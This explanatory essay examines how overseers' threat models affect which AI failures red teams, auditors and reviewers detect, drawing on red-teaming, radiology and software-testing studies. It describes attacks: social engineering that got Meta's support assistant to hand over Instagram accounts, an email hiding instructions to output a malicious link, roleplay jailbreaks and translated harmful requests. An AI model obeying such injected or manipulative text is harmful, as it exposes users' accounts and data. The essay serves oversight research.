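# How overseers' threat models shape which AI failures get noticed

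## What is a threat model, and what does it take to notice an AI failure?

Overseers are the people and organizations whose job is to find or judge the failures of an AI system. They include the companies that test their own systems before release and monitor them afterwards, as well as outside auditors, regulators and the editors of incident databases. An overseer cannot check everything, so each one starts with some idea of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and who could be harmed. That idea is the overseer's threat model. Some overseers write theirs down and debate it, but many never do.

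The term comes from computer security, where the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, by Braiterman, Shostack and colleagues, reduces the practice to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. For AI testing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines a threat model as a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. This description determines which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful output. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the testers lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a smooth talker gives them personnel files. If the testers fail with the lockpicks, the bank has learned very little about whether its staff can be talked into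 letting someone in.

A team can also adopt a threat model without choosing it, through the software it uses. Garak, a testing tool from the chipmaker Nvidia, centres on prompt injection, which is text that gets a language model to disregard its earlier instructions. A team that tests only with Garak has adopted a threat model that is mainly about prompt injection.

A red team is a group of people or programs that deliberately provokes failures in a system so that its developers can fix them. The name comes from American war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", and it reached AI through cybersecurity. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, thinks borrowing from cybersecurity was a mistake. Safety work protects a system's surroundings from the system, security work does the reverse, and threat modelling was developed for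 security. Khlaaf would rather use the methods of safety engineering to study an AI system's harms. The objection is reasonable, because a word like "threat" encourages people to look for attackers. But the term is already used more broadly. One of CSET's worked threat models concerns a chatbot that gives false legal advice to ordinary people, and it involves no attacker.

### Four frames and one chatbot

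A threat model rests on a more general outlook, or frame. Suppose a company puts a chatbot on its customer-service line and lets it look up accounts, change contact details and reset passwords. Four reviewers, each with a different frame, have a week to examine it.

Under the technical frame, a failure is a fault in the model or its training, and no one has to intend harm. A reviewer using this frame asks hundreds of ordinary questions, compares the answers with the company's actual policies and checks that resets go to the right account. These checks are useful because chatbots do invent policy-sounding answers to fill gaps, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported that courts and insurers then leave the business to pay. But the reviewer will probably overlook a clear, polite reset request from someone who does not own the account, because the chatbot handles it smoothly.

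The security reviewer tries that request on the first morning, because under the security frame a failure is an attacker's success against the system, its data or its users. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that for months before an emergency patch, attackers told the assistant they had lost access to accounts they had never owned. By the end of May instructions for the attack were circulating on Telegram, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account. A reviewer looking for such attacks has little reason to examine a wrong refund deadline.

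Misuse is closely related to security, but it can happen even when the chatbot's defences hold perfectly. The failure is that the system helps a user who means harm. The misuse reviewer asks the chatbot to write a convincing notice in the company's house style that could be used to swindle other customers, or to explain which story gets a refund for goods that never existed. These tests rarely consider honest users, so they don't examine how the chatbot's answer to an honest question could harm the person who asked it.

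The structural reviewer looks for harm that arises from how a system fits among people and institutions, often gradually and with no single cause. This reviewer may barely talk to the chatbot, but asks how many customers give up and whether any employee can still overrule it. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a public comment on customer-service rules that New York City proposed that October. The commenter described having to yell at an AI phone system for over four minutes just to leave a message for a pharmacy. Every sentence the system spoke in such a call could be correct. But a reviewer can study months of call figures without learning that one particular sentence, said to the chatbot, gives access to any customer's account.

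In practice, reviewers mix these outlooks, and a single event can fit several of them. The Meta takeovers were an attack, a technical fault (the assistant did not establish who owned the account), and a case of users instructing a system to do harm. A structural reviewer would point out that Meta meant the assistant to replace human agents in routine account recovery.

### Where the division comes from

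Three of the four frames go back to an argument in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, in which analysts look at how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. The structure is worth examining if the danger would not shrink much when one malicious person lost access or one engineer took more care. Their example is the European railways of 1914, which worked as planned and which nobody misused. On one prominent but disputed reading, the interlocking timetables still forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war.

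Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed brittle vision software. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue for their perspective, and it does show people interpreting an event through the frame they already had, as well as investigators later correcting that first interpretation.

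These categories overlap. Commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one person placed negligence between accident and misuse, as harm that nobody wanted but somebody should have prevented. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, remarked that "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The engineers who disabled Uber's brake would fit several of these descriptions.

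Later classifications use broadly similar categories but draw the boundaries differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, sorts risks by the remedy that suits them. Its categories are misuse, structural risks, mistakes and misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes and misalignment both belong to the technical frame. The paper's plan leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should keep severe ones rare. It also leaves out structural risks, largely because a developer can seldom deal with them alone, a reason unrelated to how likely or how bad the harm is.

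Security developed separately from safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) traces the same split in nuclear energy, where negotiators handled accidents and deliberate attacks separately and the two fields developed different laws and habits of sharing information. The fields also reason differently about faults. A safety engineer can estimate how often a fault will occur, while a security engineer assumes the worst case because an attacker may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million fault every time.

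### A working threat model

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme Microsoft's AI red team used to test more than 100 products. The scheme breaks each possible failure into five parts. Two of the paper's examples show how the parts fit together.

| Part | Email assistant | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | A language model that summarises a user's emails | A model that turns text into pictures |
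| Actor | A scammer | An average user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Send an email with hidden instructions to output a malicious link | Ask for "a secretary" or "a boss" without giving a gender, 50 times per prompt, and label the results by hand |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell its instructions from the user's data | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Stolen data or malware | Pictures that may reinforce stereotypes |

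The actor need not be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that most AI safety research assumes an adversary, but they consider harmful content probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it. They also advise teams to start with the impact, at the bottom of the table, and work backwards to ways of causing it. They base this advice on experience and did not compare their approach with that of teams that started from attacks.

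The team started in 2018 with conventional security flaws and attacks on older models, and has since tested how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, so an organisation can clearly expand its original threat model. But the scheme still requires an actor whose steps a tester can repeat and a weakness inside the system. The Meta takeovers would fit it easily, but thousands of customers gradually giving up on reaching their pharmacy would not, because no test session reproduces that.

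### Five steps to noticing

Noticing an AI failure takes several steps, and a threat model can interfere with each one. Someone has to probe for the failure, and the system has to show it, which testers call elicitation. Someone then has to recognise the behaviour as a failure, and someone has to record it under a heading. Finally, the record has to reach people who can act on it.

A threat model most visibly affects probing. CSET noted in a separate account of red-teaming that a company's predictions about an AI model's effects inform who joins the team and which scenarios they test. The wording of the instructions may also matter, which the experiments below examine.

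Whether a test elicits a failure depends on the test's conditions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticizes AI red teams for often testing the model without the system around it. For example, testers cannot get a chatbot to give away an account if it isn't connected to an account database.

Recognizing a failure is subtler, because two people can look at the same output and disagree about whether anything went wrong. Qi and colleagues describe such a dispute over jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. When a jailbroken model gives naive, useless instructions for building a bomb, critics focused on real-world damage are unconcerned, but a security researcher sees a failure because the guardrail was a critical part of the system.

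The event also has to be recorded as a failure. The customer-service company might log a stolen account as a successful password recovery, so that each theft improves its figures. If it does log a failure, the category it uses suggests a remedy, such as banning the user for "misuse" or fixing the vulnerability for "security". Some records are never shared. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts slow, diffuse harms among those least likely to reach a public incident database, for reasons covered in a later section.

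The steps multiply. If p₁ to p₅ are the chances that a failure gets through each step, given that it got through the one before, the chance that anyone notices and can act is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If every step has a probability of 0.8, P is about 0.33, but if a frame halves two of those probabilities, P falls to about 0.08. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how modest biases at several steps could hide most failures of a given kind without completely blocking any step.

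### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that threat models shape what overseers notice can be meant in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, a threat model determines which failures overseers find, because at least one of the five factors is zero for any failure outside it. In the weak sense, a threat model only changes the odds, because some factors are lower for those failures but none is zero.

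The difference between the weak and strong claims matters to anyone with a testing budget. Suppose the weak claim is true, and a tester with the wrong frame has a 2 percent chance per session of encountering a certain failure and noticing it. If the sessions are independent, the tester has about a 98 percent chance of noticing the failure at least once in 200 sessions, so more testing can make up for the wrong frame. Under the strong claim, the tester would not notice the failure in any of the 200 sessions without changing frames.

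In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) comes close to the strong claim. A benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) covers the harms its makers thought of, and no attacker working within the set, human or automated, can find a harm they left out. Gaikwad cites cryptography as a precedent. Academics spent about two decades scrutinising the mathematics of cryptographic systems before a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and human procedure.

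Gaikwad also ran a small experiment, putting 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark to an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts when the requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second program judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, so the exact rates are not very reliable. The result also poses a problem for the strong claim, because translating requests from the existing English list was enough to expose failures. The original test lacked other languages, which is a matter of elicitation. The experiment could not show whether testers would have missed a harm that was absent from the list.

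To distinguish the claims, researchers would have to examine the same system under different frames while holding effort and skill equal. Comparing a team of hackers with a team of sociologists wouldn't work, because the teams differ in far more than outlook. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a suitable design, since it fixes the attacker and the method and varies only the instructions. It measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful output, which captures yield but not coverage, the share of all the system's failures that testers find. Measuring coverage requires something more, such as a system in which the experimenters have planted known failures of all four kinds. Testing recognition requires a separate trial in which reviewers with different frames judge identical transcripts.

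If the strong claim is right, testers will find almost none of the planted failures outside their threat model, however long they work. If they find fewer of those failures than of the ones inside it, but find more with extra time, the weak claim is right.

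## Do people who look for one kind of fault miss others?

Most of the useful measurements of what a narrow search misses come from older fields such as radiology, software inspection and usability testing, because researchers there can often count all the faults. A biopsy establishes which mammograms show a cancer, and a researcher who plants 29 errors in a document knows how many a reader missed. AI testers almost never have a complete list of faults to check against.

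### Looking straight at it

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes in a basketball video, and many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in stacks of CT slides, which are cross-sectional X-ray images, and added a picture of a gorilla to a handful of the slides. Only four noticed it, according to the summary in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023).

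Drew's team also tracked the radiologists' eyes, and most of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Telling them to check every part of every slide would therefore not have helped much. A person searching for small, pale, round spots gives priority to those features and may never notice an object that lacks them, however large it is.

A gorilla in a lung scan is artificial, though, and missing it harms no patient. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists also learn to look for incidental findings, which are medically significant signs outside the main target of the search, and that some have specific strategies for catching them. Williams and colleagues (2021) therefore used a real finding. They gave radiologists chest scans that included a large breast mass, and 66 percent of those looking for lung nodules missed it. In a follow-up, they asked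 other radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3 percent missed it. This is close to a direct test of how much a narrow brief makes people miss. There is little comparable work, since *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found only five papers on the subject in radiology.

Expertise gives some protection against this blindness. None of the novices who searched the CT slides saw the gorilla, and skilled basketball players notice the one in the video more often than beginners do. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can also increase the blindness. Radiologists who have spotted one abnormality in an image are also sometimes less likely to notice a second.

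### When the fault is rare

People also miss things they are looking for when those things rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in the laboratory. Most earlier laboratory experiments had included a target in at least half of the trials.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal caseload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1 percent of the cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory, so at least those seven were not too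 faint to see.

The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one, and also give up sooner on each picture. Demanding stronger evidence should reduce false alarms, and the rate was lower in the clinic (20 percent) than in the laboratory (27 percent), although a difference of that size could be chance. Evans and colleagues think the habit serves people well in ordinary life, where someone who believes they have seen a flying saucer is probably wrong. Their comparison is flawed because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that no patient depended on them. This was unavoidable, since raising the share of clinic patients with cancer to half would have revealed the experiment.

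Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes the idea that people give up too early, at least for moving displays. The effect also doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

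Players of a luggage-screening game had to watch for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. The players seem to have adjusted to how often each item came up. If AI reviewers do the same, someone who sees rude answers every day could keep noticing rudeness but miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand transcripts.

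Reminding people of one kind of target mainly helps them find that kind. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that people searching for letters missed fewer rare targets when the experiments included extra trials with known targets and feedback afterwards. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials.

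Rarity can have the opposite effect on judgements. People who seldom see a clear case of something may broaden their idea of it to include milder cases. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares the two tendencies and examines the role of feedback. Reviewers of AI outputs often get no feedback on their judgements, and it is hard to predict which way they would err.

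### Reading as a tester, a designer or a user

If a narrow search hides other faults, a team could give each member a different search. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) tried this with software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers reviewed requirements documents, which set out what a program must do. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will later work from the document. The "tester" drafts a test for each requirement, the "designer" sketches a design and the "user" writes a manual. A reviewer drafting a test will notice, for example, that a requirement never gives the units.

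Two of the documents described everyday systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and two described NASA flight software. Each document contained 15 to 29 planted defects. On the first day, every developer reviewed two documents in the usual way. Two days later, each learned one perspective and applied it to the other two documents. The developers worked alone, and the experimenters later combined their lists to simulate teams of three.

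In the main run in 1995, teams with three perspectives found 62 percent of the defects in the everyday documents, while teams using the usual method found 48 percent. On the NASA documents, they found 85 percent, compared with 79 percent for the usual method. A pilot in 1994 produced a smaller gain on the everyday documents and almost none on the NASA ones.

Diversity doesn't explain the whole gain, because individual reviewers also improved in the 1995 run, from about 25 to 32 percent on the everyday documents. Everyone used the new technique second, and there was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from practice. The perspectives also overlapped. Reviewers found 23 of the cash-machine document's 29 defects, and all three perspectives caught five of those. On one NASA document, all three caught eight of 15. Experienced developers were more likely to drift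 back to their old habits, and one of them admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do."

Later experiments had conflicting results. In one with eighteen participants, three-person teams with assigned perspectives were 41 percent more effective than teams using checklists. In another, the three perspectives did not differ significantly in the defects they covered, which suggests that a mixed team may do no better than one that shares a single perspective.

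An earlier experiment is more relevant to whether focusing on one kind of fault makes people miss others. Porter and colleagues (1995), whose results Basili and colleagues summarise, told reviewers to concentrate on one class of defect, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. These reviewers did about 35 percent better than reviewers who had a checklist or no set method, and they were no worse at detecting defects outside their assigned class. That is hard to reconcile with the missed breast mass. The difference may be that a radiologist can search the lungs without attending to the breast, whereas someone checking data types has to read the sentences that contain the other errors.

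### One program, four methods

A person with a narrow assignment can still notice other faults, but a testing method may be less flexible. Austin and Williams (2011) compared four ways of finding security weaknesses in medical-records software, and Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a program with almost four million lines of code. In planned manual testing, people write and run test cases based on a security standard. In exploratory testing, they use their experience to decide how to attack the program. The other two methods use automated tools, one that attacks the running program and one that scans its source code for suspicious patterns.

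| Method | Weaknesses found | Weaknesses no other method found |
|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | 37 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 |
| Automated attacks | 23 | 13 |
| Source-code scans | 823 | 822 |

The four methods found 1,033 weaknesses, but only 30 turned up under more than one method, and only one turned up under all four. Scans produced most of the total, and most of what they found was minor, but the overlap is still low without them. The other three methods found 211 weaknesses, and only one method found each of about 86 percent of those. The counts partly reflect effort, since 62 students did the exploratory testing. The overlap was also uneven, since other methods found 26 of the 37 weaknesses from planned testing.

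Two tools of the same type differed almost as much. Elder's team used two source-code scanners, which found only ten weaknesses in common. One scanner found 58 injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands into a program through an input such as a web form, and the other found none. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) had already described the findings of different tools as "largely orthogonal".

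The manual test plans come closest to written threat models. In Austin's plan, 58 of 137 test cases concerned logging and auditing, meaning whether the software kept proper records of who had done what. Testers using it on three medical-records systems found 136 weaknesses, 99 of them logging failures. Elder's plan followed a newer standard and had only five such cases out of 131. Testers using it found three logging failures in OpenMRS. The two teams tested different software, so Elder and colleagues say only that the plans may help explain the gap between the studies. There is stronger evidence within Elder's study, where exploratory testers, who had no plan, found nine other logging failures in OpenMRS.

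Some results favour the strong claim that a failure outside the threat model has no chance of being discovered. Elder's team deliberately left out the tools that look for outdated third-party components, and none of the four methods found any. If OpenMRS had such components, more hours with the same methods would probably not have revealed them.

But a search for one kind of fault can also turn up another. One automated tool raised 2,537 alerts for path traversal, an attack that tricks a program into opening files it should keep closed. When researchers checked the alerts, 53 pointed to real weaknesses, none of them path traversal. The tool had triggered these other faults, but people had to recognise them.

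### Four people, the same recordings

Reviewers can disagree a great deal even when they use the same method on the same material. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, gave four evaluators the same videotapes of four test sessions and asked each to list the problems users had with the system. Of the 93 problems they listed in total, only 20 percent were reported by all four evaluators, and 46 percent were each reported by only one. The evaluators agreed more about severe problems, but only 41 percent of those were reported by all four. Because they all watched the same tapes, these differences came from what each evaluator recognised as a problem.

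Usability evaluators who examine the same system often report different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen) reviewed eleven studies and found the effect among both novices and experienced evaluators. Hertzum and Jacobsen's figures for agreement between evaluators range from 5 to 65 percent, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nine experienced professionals analysed the same set of moderated sessions, and each reported on average a third of the problems the group found. Part of the disagreement comes from counting, because two evaluators may describe the same difficulty in different words, and even independent experts who compare evaluators' lists disagree about which entries match.

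Nobody had given these evaluators different threat models, so much of what any one reviewer misses has nothing to do with threat models. An experiment on threat models therefore needs several reviewers for each one. With only one security reviewer and one structural reviewer, ordinary disagreement between two people would look like an effect of their threat models.

### After the accident

Accident investigators start from a failure that people have already noticed, but their assumptions still affect what they report. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined the assumptions in eight investigation manuals about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several factors combine along a path that leads to the accident. The manuals generally directed investigators to human,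 technical and organisational factors and to information. The causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

Few investigators consciously choose their model of how accidents happen. An article from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes such models as "rarely visible or explicitly recognised". Its examples are falling dominoes and slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. IChemE considers linear models inadequate for a modern process plant, where people and equipment interact in ways that nobody can fully trace. An investigator looking for the first domino will have trouble with gradual harm that has none, which is the kind of harm the structural frame is meant to catch.

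This evidence is weaker than the experiments because Lundberg's team studied only the instructions in investigators' manuals. A proper test would give the same accident to investigators with different manuals. But the evidence does bear on whether people correct a bad model once a failure has exposed it, which the experiments don't address. Reiman and Rollenhagen doubt that people do. They observe that major accidents have contradicted people's models of safety, but only until someone explained in hindsight how the accident fitted the existing view. Even a correct diagnosis may not determine the remedy. In *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg and colleagues looked at what influences investigators' recommendations besides the causes they have found.

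### Which results carry over to AI testing

The comparisons of methods apply best to AI. AI red teams also combine planned test cases, free exploration and automated attacks, and there is no obvious reason why the faults found by each method should overlap much more in a chatbot than in a medical-records program. A team whose test plan is mostly about prompt injection should expect to find mostly prompt injection, much as Austin found mostly logging failures when following a test plan.

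The effect of rare targets probably applies to people who read chatbot transcripts, since most transcripts are harmless. It is much less clear whether the effect applies to software that grades transcripts. Software doesn't have lapses of attention, but somebody still has to choose what it grades for, and Elder's two scanners show how much the results can depend on that choice.

These percentages do not carry over to chatbots, because nobody has a complete list of a chatbot's failures. Basili's team could report 62 percent coverage because they had planted the defects themselves. Even the 1,033 weaknesses in OpenMRS are only those somebody found, and Elder and colleagues expect that further techniques would turn up more. AI developers can measure how much two teams' findings overlap, but estimating coverage from that overlap takes further assumptions.

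A bigger obstacle is recognizing a failure as a failure. A radiologist who missed the breast mass will usually see it when a colleague points to it, and a biopsy can settle a doubtful case. Many AI failures remain open to dispute even after someone points them out. Suppose a chatbot tells a grieving user to see a counsellor and declines to talk any further. One reviewer may call that a sensible precaution and another a failure, though both have read every word. Usability testing is the closest parallel, because its evaluators have no answer key either. They disagree widely about what counts as a problem, even though they presumably share a rough idea of what makes a program usable. AI reviewers with different values would probably agree even less.

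Experimenters could plant failures in an AI system and check which ones reviewers miss, but this would cover only failures that the experimenters had thought of and agreed to call failures. Such an experiment could show whether a security reviewer overlooks a planted factual error. It would reveal much less about cases where people disagree over whether the AI failed.

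## Does it matter who is on the red team?

Companies and governments that bring in outside testers usually expect different people to find different failures. A tester's background may affect elicitation, because people with different backgrounds try different things on a system, and recognition, because they disagree about which responses are failures. Background can mean profession or demographics, such as ethnicity, nationality or first language. A nurse and a security engineer probably differ more in their threat models than two security engineers from different countries do, but most of the research concerns demographics.

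### Crowds, experts and language models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to get chatbots to say harmful things. The workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people made roughly 80 percent of them. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, 82 percent were white, about two thirds had a degree and none was under 25.

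Anthropic collected the survey answers anonymously, so nobody could check whether people with different backgrounds attacked differently. The other evidence is only suggestive. The researchers saw no requests for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that experts might have thought to ask for it, but also that the instructions could have mentioned it. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the crowd's data. But the staff knew the models well and had different incentives. Anthropic paid most of the crowdworkers for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template that asked for insulting words.

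*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, including this one, and found three kinds of team: handpicked experts, crowds, and language models that attack other models or themselves. The crowds worked under time limits and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so they may never have tested the harder ones. The experts had more time and pursued different risks in more depth, and some got access to models without their safety guardrails. The language models depended on software that scored replies for offensiveness and had been trained on only certain kinds of offence.

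These differences can't be attributed to the testers alone, because each kind of team also had different resources. A crowd given a month and a model without safeguards might have behaved more like the experts. The review also relied on what companies had chosen to publish.

A developer's threat model can also influence which experts join the red team. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company does its threat modelling first, and the resulting priorities guide whom it recruits. Outside testers can later refine or expand the focus. If a team full of biologists then finds mostly biological risks, this may reflect OpenAI's threat model as much as the biologists' own.

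### Judging the output

The most informative experiment on testers' backgrounds comes from Google DeepMind. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 225 red teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024. The instructions gave each red teamer a rule to make the chatbot break. For the rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. Two annotators then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and if they strongly disagreed, a third person weighed their reasons.

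These annotators normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers had outsiders annotate some conversations for comparison. The researchers also planned for group members to make half the attacks on each group and outsiders to make the other half. The design therefore tests recognition and elicitation separately. In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least that large if group members and outsiders did not really differ.

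| Measure | Group members | Outsiders | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator judged the hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Annotator judged the stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Annotator judged the rule broken, both rules pooled | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attack broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attack broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

The pooled figure for outsiders is unreliable. It is 39 percent in the paper's main table, 30 percent in the text and 38 percent in an appendix. None of these can be right if the figure simply combines the two rules, because the outsiders' rates for the separate rules were all 40 or 41 percent. The separate figures are easier to interpret. Group members saw noticeably more hate speech than outsiders, but there was no clear difference for stereotypes. Even the hate speech result comes mostly from comparing different conversations,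 because only 17 percent of the conversations on the two rules were annotated by both group members and outsiders.

Group members and outsiders tended to notice different failures. Group members were more likely to object when the chatbot alluded to the group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot failed to challenge it. A company that replaced all its outside annotators with group members might therefore miss some failures it used to catch, even as it caught new ones. Weidinger and colleagues drew this contrast from a sample of the annotators' explanations, so it is more tentative than the percentages.

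Some failures are nearly impossible to notice without local knowledge. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held an exercise for 54 people from nine Asian countries, mainly experts on language and culture. In one conversation from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), a participant asked a chatbot for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The chatbot named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. These are typically Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and the participant objected that the chatbot had given each man the vice that local stereotypes assign to his ethnic group. A reader who didn't know which ethnic groups the names suggest would see a harmless story about remorse.

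A Thai team tested a chatbot with a false, insulting explanation of an idiom about old chickens and snakehead fish. The chatbot agreed that the idiom describes a stubborn, self-centred old woman, but Thais often use it for someone clever or experienced. A reviewer who didn't know Thai could have missed the failure even with a perfect translation of the exchange.

Belonging to the right group doesn't settle what counts as a failure, though. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked Americans of different ages and ethnicities to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed careless raters, leaving 104 people who had each judged every conversation. About 33 percent of their judgements were "unsafe" and just over 60 percent were "safe". The raters disagreed a lot, and some demographic characteristics influenced their judgements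 more than others.

Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from mistakes and poorly designed questions. For example, their quality checks removed 19 raters, including people who had given every conversation the same label. That usually indicates carelessness, but someone who honestly considered all 350 conversations acceptable would also have given them all the same label.

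Matching annotators to the targeted group doesn't seem to make them agree much more either. In Anthropic's exercise, agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In STAR, which used matching, the comparable figure was 0.47. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different questions and slightly different statistics.

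### Provoking the failure

STAR found no significant difference between group members and outsiders as attackers. Group members got the model to break some rule in 41 percent of attacks, compared with 35 percent for outsiders, but outsiders did slightly better at getting it to break the rule they had been assigned. The test could have missed a modest advantage for group members.

A more serious limitation is that the instructions specified which rule to break and which group to target, so most of the threat model was the same for all the attackers. The experiment could show whether group members were better at carrying out a given attack, but not whether they would have thought of attacks that outsiders would never try. If attackers' backgrounds matter most when they decide what to look for, STAR would have missed most of the effect.

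In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues gave testers more freedom. Many South Koreans regard universities outside Seoul as inferior, and the researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities. The participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to get popular chatbots to express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

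Many of them turned discrimination they had experienced or heard about into test scenarios. One private tutor had learned from older students that parents in a competitive neighbourhood usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked a chatbot to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and afterwards disparages the candidate to a friend on the phone. Others used job interviews, blind dates and family meals. They also treated their own discomfort during a conversation as a sign to press further.

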